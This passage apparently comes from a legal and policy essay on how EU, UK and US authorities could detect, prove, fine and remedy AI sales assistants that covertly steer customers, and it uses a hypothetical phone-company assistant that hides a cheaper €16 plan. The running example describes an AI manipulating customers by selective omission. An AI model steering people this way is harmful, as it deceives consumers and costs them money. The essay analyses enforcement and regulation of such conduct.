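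False statements are easier to prove than covert manipulation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal awarded a passenger about C$650 in damages because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A screenshot of the phone company's assistant would show only that it recommended a plan the company really sells.

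The first sign of covert steering is therefore more likely to come from an employee, a competitor or a consumer organisation that tests the assistant. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of consumer law or the AI Act. Approved consumer organisations can also send formal alerts to the authorities. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* welcomes the planned enforcement reform partly because it would give a larger role to the organisations that send these alerts.

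### Getting hold of the evidence

Most of the relevant authorities can both pose as customers and demand a company's records.

| Authority | Records it can demand | Test purchases |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer authorities | Any relevant documents and data, including from suppliers | Yes, under a false identity if necessary |
| Authorities that enforce the AI Act | Documents, technical specifications and data, and sometimes access to software | Yes, and they may reverse-engineer what they obtain |
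| UK CMA | Any information it needs, with fines of up to 1% of turnover for refusing | Yes |
| US FTC | Documents and testimony, through demands that a court can enforce | Yes |

EU law guarantees the consumer authorities' powers for cross-border cases. In a purely domestic case they depend on national law.

Test purchases can show that the assistant leaves out the €16 plan, but the authority needs the company's records to find out why and how many real customers changed their choice. The most useful records are the score the software firm used to tune the assistant, the date of each update and the weekly share of customers who chose each plan. If the share choosing a more expensive plan rose from 20% to 45% in the week of an update, the authority has a strong case without reading any private conversations.

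But the phone company could have few records to show an inspector without having broken any rule. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which do not include an ordinary sales assistant, and data protection law encourages companies to delete conversations. The software firm probably has better records, but it may be outside the EU. The proposed reform of the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation would require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU who cooperates with the authorities, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

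### Who has to prove what

Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the authority bears the whole burden of proof, so the company doesn't have to prove that its assistant is honest.

EU consumer law also puts the burden of proof mainly on the authority. But Article 12 of the 2005 directive lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat a claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. If the assistant says the €20 plan has better coverage, the phone company has to prove it. Similarly, the US FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Neither rule helps when the assistant never mentions the €16 plan, because there is no claim for the company to prove.

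ECC-Net (2026), the network of European Consumer Centres that advises people on cross-border purchases, wants to shift the burden of proof further for subscriptions. Traders would have to document each customer's informed consent, and without that record the law would presume that the customer had not consented. ECC-Net argues that consumer rights are hard to enforce when the proof is left to individual consumers or "under-resourced authorities". The argument is persuasive for subscription traps, because the trader designed the sign-up page and can easily store what the customer saw and clicked.

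It wouldn't solve the mobile-plan case, where every customer knowingly agreed to pay €20. A presumption for steering would have to concern the assistant. For example, if a company tuned its assistant for revenue and can't produce a comparison with a neutral version, the law could presume that the tuning distorted customers' choices. The company could rebut this by running the comparison.

The objection is that a business could then pay a huge fine for poor record-keeping. This objection is stronger because of *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), in which the Court of Justice held that a large fine for unfair commercial practices can be criminal in nature, even if national law calls it administrative. Defendants facing such fines are entitled to the presumption of innocence. Lawmakers could limit the presumption against the business to orders to stop and compensation, and keep the full burden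 of proof on the authority when it seeks a punitive fine.

### How large the fine must be

If steering earns a company G and the chance of a fine is p, the fine F removes the expected gain only if

p × F > G

The phone company gains €2.4 million a year. If authorities catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed €24 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. A fine equal to the gain would hardly deter anyone, because the company would expect to pay €240,000 and keep €2.16 million.

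For coordinated cross-border cases, EU consumer law requires member states to set maximum fines of at least 4% of a trader's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would keep these amounts (Article 35(3) and (4)) and let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Article 35(6)). A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €500 million of it in the countries concerned, would face a maximum of €20 million from national authorities applying the 4% minimum and €600 million from the Commission.

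For comparison, suppose that the phone company has a turnover of €300 million, all in the countries concerned, and that each of these laws applies to it:

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for the phone company | Chance of a fine needed to cancel a €2.4 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law, national authorities | 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or more if national law allows | €12 million | 20% |
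| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | €18 million | 13% |
| UK consumer law | 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher | €30 million | 8% |
| AI Act, Article 5 | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | €35 million | 7% |

If a firm has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, only the UK and AI Act maximums are high enough to deter it. But the steering may not cause enough harm to breach the AI Act, and the maximum under EU consumer law, which covers steering more easily, may be too low. The AI Act's maximum is also much lower for small and medium-sized businesses, which face the lower of €35 million and 7% of annual worldwide turnover. A software firm with a turnover of €20 million would risk a fine of at most €1.4 million.

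These figures probably understate the problem, because authorities rarely impose the maximum. If the steering continued for three years before anyone noticed, the gain would be €7.2 million and the fine would have to exceed €72 million, more than any maximum in the table. But bad publicity and refunds also cost money, so a smaller fine would deter a company that also has to repay €2.4 million.

One case in ten is only an assumption, and it may be too high. BEUC cites a study published by the Commission in 2022, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Authorities have acted against only a small fraction of these, although inspectors can see dark patterns on a screen. They would presumably catch an even smaller share of companies that covertly steer consumers in private conversations.

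Raising the chance of detection works as well as raising the fine. If authorities caught one case in five, the necessary fine would fall to €12 million, which is within even the lowest maximum in the table. Lawmakers would therefore do better to provide for test purchases and compulsory records than to raise the maximum fine by another percentage point.

### The closest cases so far

No authority appears to have fined a company under Article 5 of the AI Act or consumer law for using AI to covertly steer consumers' purchases. The closest cases involve older sales methods, or chatbots that caused other problems.

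The largest is the FTC's case against Amazon over its Prime subscription. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion ($1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds) without admitting wrongdoing. The total is about $71 per person for the estimated 35 million affected, or roughly half of Prime's $139 annual fee. Some of them had cancelled quickly or used the service, so it is unclear whether the settlement exceeded what Amazon had gained.

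The FTC could show the court the screens that Amazon's customers had clicked through, and it had internal messages, including one that called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". It might have neither kind of evidence against the phone company, because an assistant that has learned to steer customers has a different conversation with each one, and its developers may never have discussed the steering.

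The FTC would also have a weaker legal position than it had against Amazon, where the penalty relied on a federal statute on online subscriptions. The agency generally can't impose a penalty for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act alone. Since *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), it also can't obtain refunds through its usual route to court. A slower procedure remains, but the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The phone company might therefore face only an order to stop, and would pay penalties only if it broke that order.

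An Australian case is closer to the mobile-plan example. In October 2025, the country's consumer authority sued Microsoft over how it raised Microsoft 365 prices when it added its Copilot assistant. The authority alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper "Classic" plan that left out Copilot. Customers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. In this case AI was the product, and Microsoft sold it through ordinary emails and a blog post, so the authority could quote the same text for every customer.

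In 2024 the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app, agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims by the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney that they had sent users fake, computer-generated messages that seemed to come from friends. Users could then pay for a subscription that supposedly revealed who had written to them. Existing law handles plain lying of this kind well.

Cases about modern chatbots have mostly concerned accuracy and the safety of children. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The same month, Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that its companion chatbots endangered children. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain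 how they test companion chatbots and earn money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not allege a breach, but the FTC could use the same power to obtain evidence that outsiders lack about sales assistants.

### Getting customers' money back

A fine goes to the state, so customers need a separate remedy. Article 11a of the 2005 directive, added in 2019, requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. Member states can set conditions, and Germany awards damages only if the trader acted intentionally or negligently. The phone company could dispute that it did so if its supplier's tuning caused the steering. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, breaches of Chapter III of the proposed Act would also lead directly to the remedies available under the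 general ban.

A customer who wants her €48 back then has to show that the steering changed her own decision. Nobody can tell which 50,000 of the 90,000 customers on the €20 plan were steered, so the result depends on the standard of proof:

- If a court asks what is more likely than not, the chance that steering explains any one customer's choice is 56%. All 90,000 would win, and the company would pay €4.32 million for a €2.4 million loss.
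- If weaker steering had raised the share only to 35%, the chance would be 43%. Nobody would win, although customers had lost €1.44 million.
- If a court has to be convinced to a standard close to certainty, as in many continental systems, nobody wins in either case.

Compensation in proportion to probability avoids these jumps. Each of the 90,000 customers would get 56% of €48, or about €26.67, and the company would repay €2.4 million. Some customers would be compensated for money they had not lost and others would get too little, but the total would match what customers lost. A court could also order the company to charge everyone on the €20 plan €16 for the rest of the contract, which would prevent further losses without any inquiry into the past.

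No consumer will hire a lawyer to recover €26.67, so collective actions are the only realistic route. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers for breaches of unfair-practices law or the AI Act. They can get an order stopping a practice without proving that anyone lost money. If an organisation has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the defendant or a third party to disclose more, which could include the software firm's tuning records. The organisation can also use an authority's final decision as evidence, so waiting for one will often make sense.

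How much customers recover depends on whether they have to sign up. In the Netherlands, a collective action can cover all affected residents unless they opt out, while in Germany consumers have to register. If 5% of the 90,000 customers registered and each received €26.67, the company would pay about €120,000 and keep most of its gain. Collective actions are becoming more common across the EU, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

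US customers' contracts may also bar them from bringing claims as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), phone customers objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court upheld a contract clause that required customers to arbitrate individually and ruled out class actions. A similar clause could leave the phone company's customers with 50,000 separate claims worth about $50 each, and hardly anyone would bring one.

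### The gap in AI liability law

Customers might prefer to sue the software firm, particularly if it tuned the assistant without the phone company's knowledge. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover overpaying for a mobile plan, because that is a purely financial loss and the directive compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Someone who suffered a medically recognised psychological injury from a manipulative companion app could use the directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

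The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. For systems that aren't high-risk, courts could have done this only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

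The withdrawn proposal would have given the phone company's customers only limited help. Its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems, and customers would still have needed a right under national law to recover purely financial losses from a business they had no contract with. Many legal systems restrict such claims. For now, customers have to sue the phone company, which can then try to recover the money from its supplier if the contract between them allows it.

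### One enforcer or several

Xinhua reports that the Commission currently coordinates national consumer authorities but can't enforce the rules itself. Article 30(4) of the Digital Fairness Act and the new cooperation regulation would let it investigate and fine companies directly for what EU law calls "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current regulation, these are infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps this definition, the Commission could take a case against a general assistant with users throughout the EU, while national authorities will still handle cases against a phone company that operates in one country.

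Central enforcement makes sense for AI systems because one tuning decision can affect customers in 27 countries at once. A small national authority may not have anyone who can examine a training score, and 27 authorities shouldn't each have to hire someone. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large companies. *Enforcement spotlight* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) cites the Commission's fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. However, those rules apply to a handful of companies the Commission had already named, while consumer law applies to every trader.

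Consumer groups support stronger powers for the Commission. Three retail associations, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe, oppose much of the Digital Fairness Act but accept these powers in principle, provided that they are "clearly defined and proportionate". The associations want action against sellers outside the EU that ignore the existing rules.

The main objection is that too many authorities would have jurisdiction over the same conduct. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), a statement for the technology industry association CCIA Europe, warns of an "enforcement maze" in which consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities all oversee AI chatbots and agents. CCIA's members include some of the companies the Commission would be most likely to fine, but Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules, also asks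 lawmakers to clarify how the overlapping rules and authorities fit together.

The same conduct can fall under three authorities. In the case of the customer who mentions that she is behind on her rent and hears only about the €20 plan, the consumer authority could treat this as an unfair practice, the AI Act authority as exploitation of her economic situation, and the data protection authority as unlawful use of personal data. Each would need the same logs and might ask for them separately. The company could receive conflicting orders, for example to keep conversations as evidence and to delete them for privacy.

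More seriously, a small fine can block a large one. In the Volkswagen case, Italy had fined the company €5 million for misleading buyers about diesel emissions. A German fine of €1 billion became final while Volkswagen was still appealing against the Italian one. The Court of Justice held that Italy couldn't maintain its fine for the same facts unless strict conditions were met, including coordination between the two proceedings. The larger fine became final first in that case, but in another the smaller one could. If a national authority quickly fined a company €500,000 for steering, the company could argue that a later Commission fine of €100 million would punish it twice.

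This is a reason to coordinate the authorities, but a weak reason to leave enforcement entirely to national ones. The cooperation proposal would set deadlines for the main steps in cross-border cases and improve the coordination of penalties, according to EUbusiness. Lawmakers should also require one authority to lead each case, collect the logs once and share them with the others, and should bar any authority from closing the case with a fine before the others have had a chance to object. The procedure should include the AI Act authorities, because consumer authorities could otherwise coordinate with each other and still clash with the AI Act authorities.

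### Bans that are easy to prove

An authority with a fixed budget can pursue more cases if each one is cheaper to prove. Suppose it has €1 million a year. Proving that a design distorted consumers' choices costs €250,000 in experts, data and court time, while proving that a company used a banned design costs €25,000. The authority could bring four distortion cases a year or 40 banned-design cases. Outright bans would therefore increase the chance of a fine, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter companies.

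These bans cover harmless conduct if they are worded too broadly. In the CCIA statement, Alexandre Roure objects that the proposed ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though not of the ban. Lawmakers could exempt security and privacy reminders, or limit the ban to prompts that encourage people to spend money, share data or stay.

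Authorities will still have to prove a breach case by case when the steering is of a kind nobody has thought to ban. Sibony and colleagues class the whole of Article 10 as an outright ban, but for designs outside the annex an authority would still need evidence of the interface's likely effect. Leaving out the €16 plan could be banned outright or left to case-by-case proof. If the law required an assistant to state the price of any cheaper plan on identical terms, an inspector could prove a breach with one test conversation. Without that requirement, the inspector would need the tuning records, a neutral comparison and probably a statistician's help.
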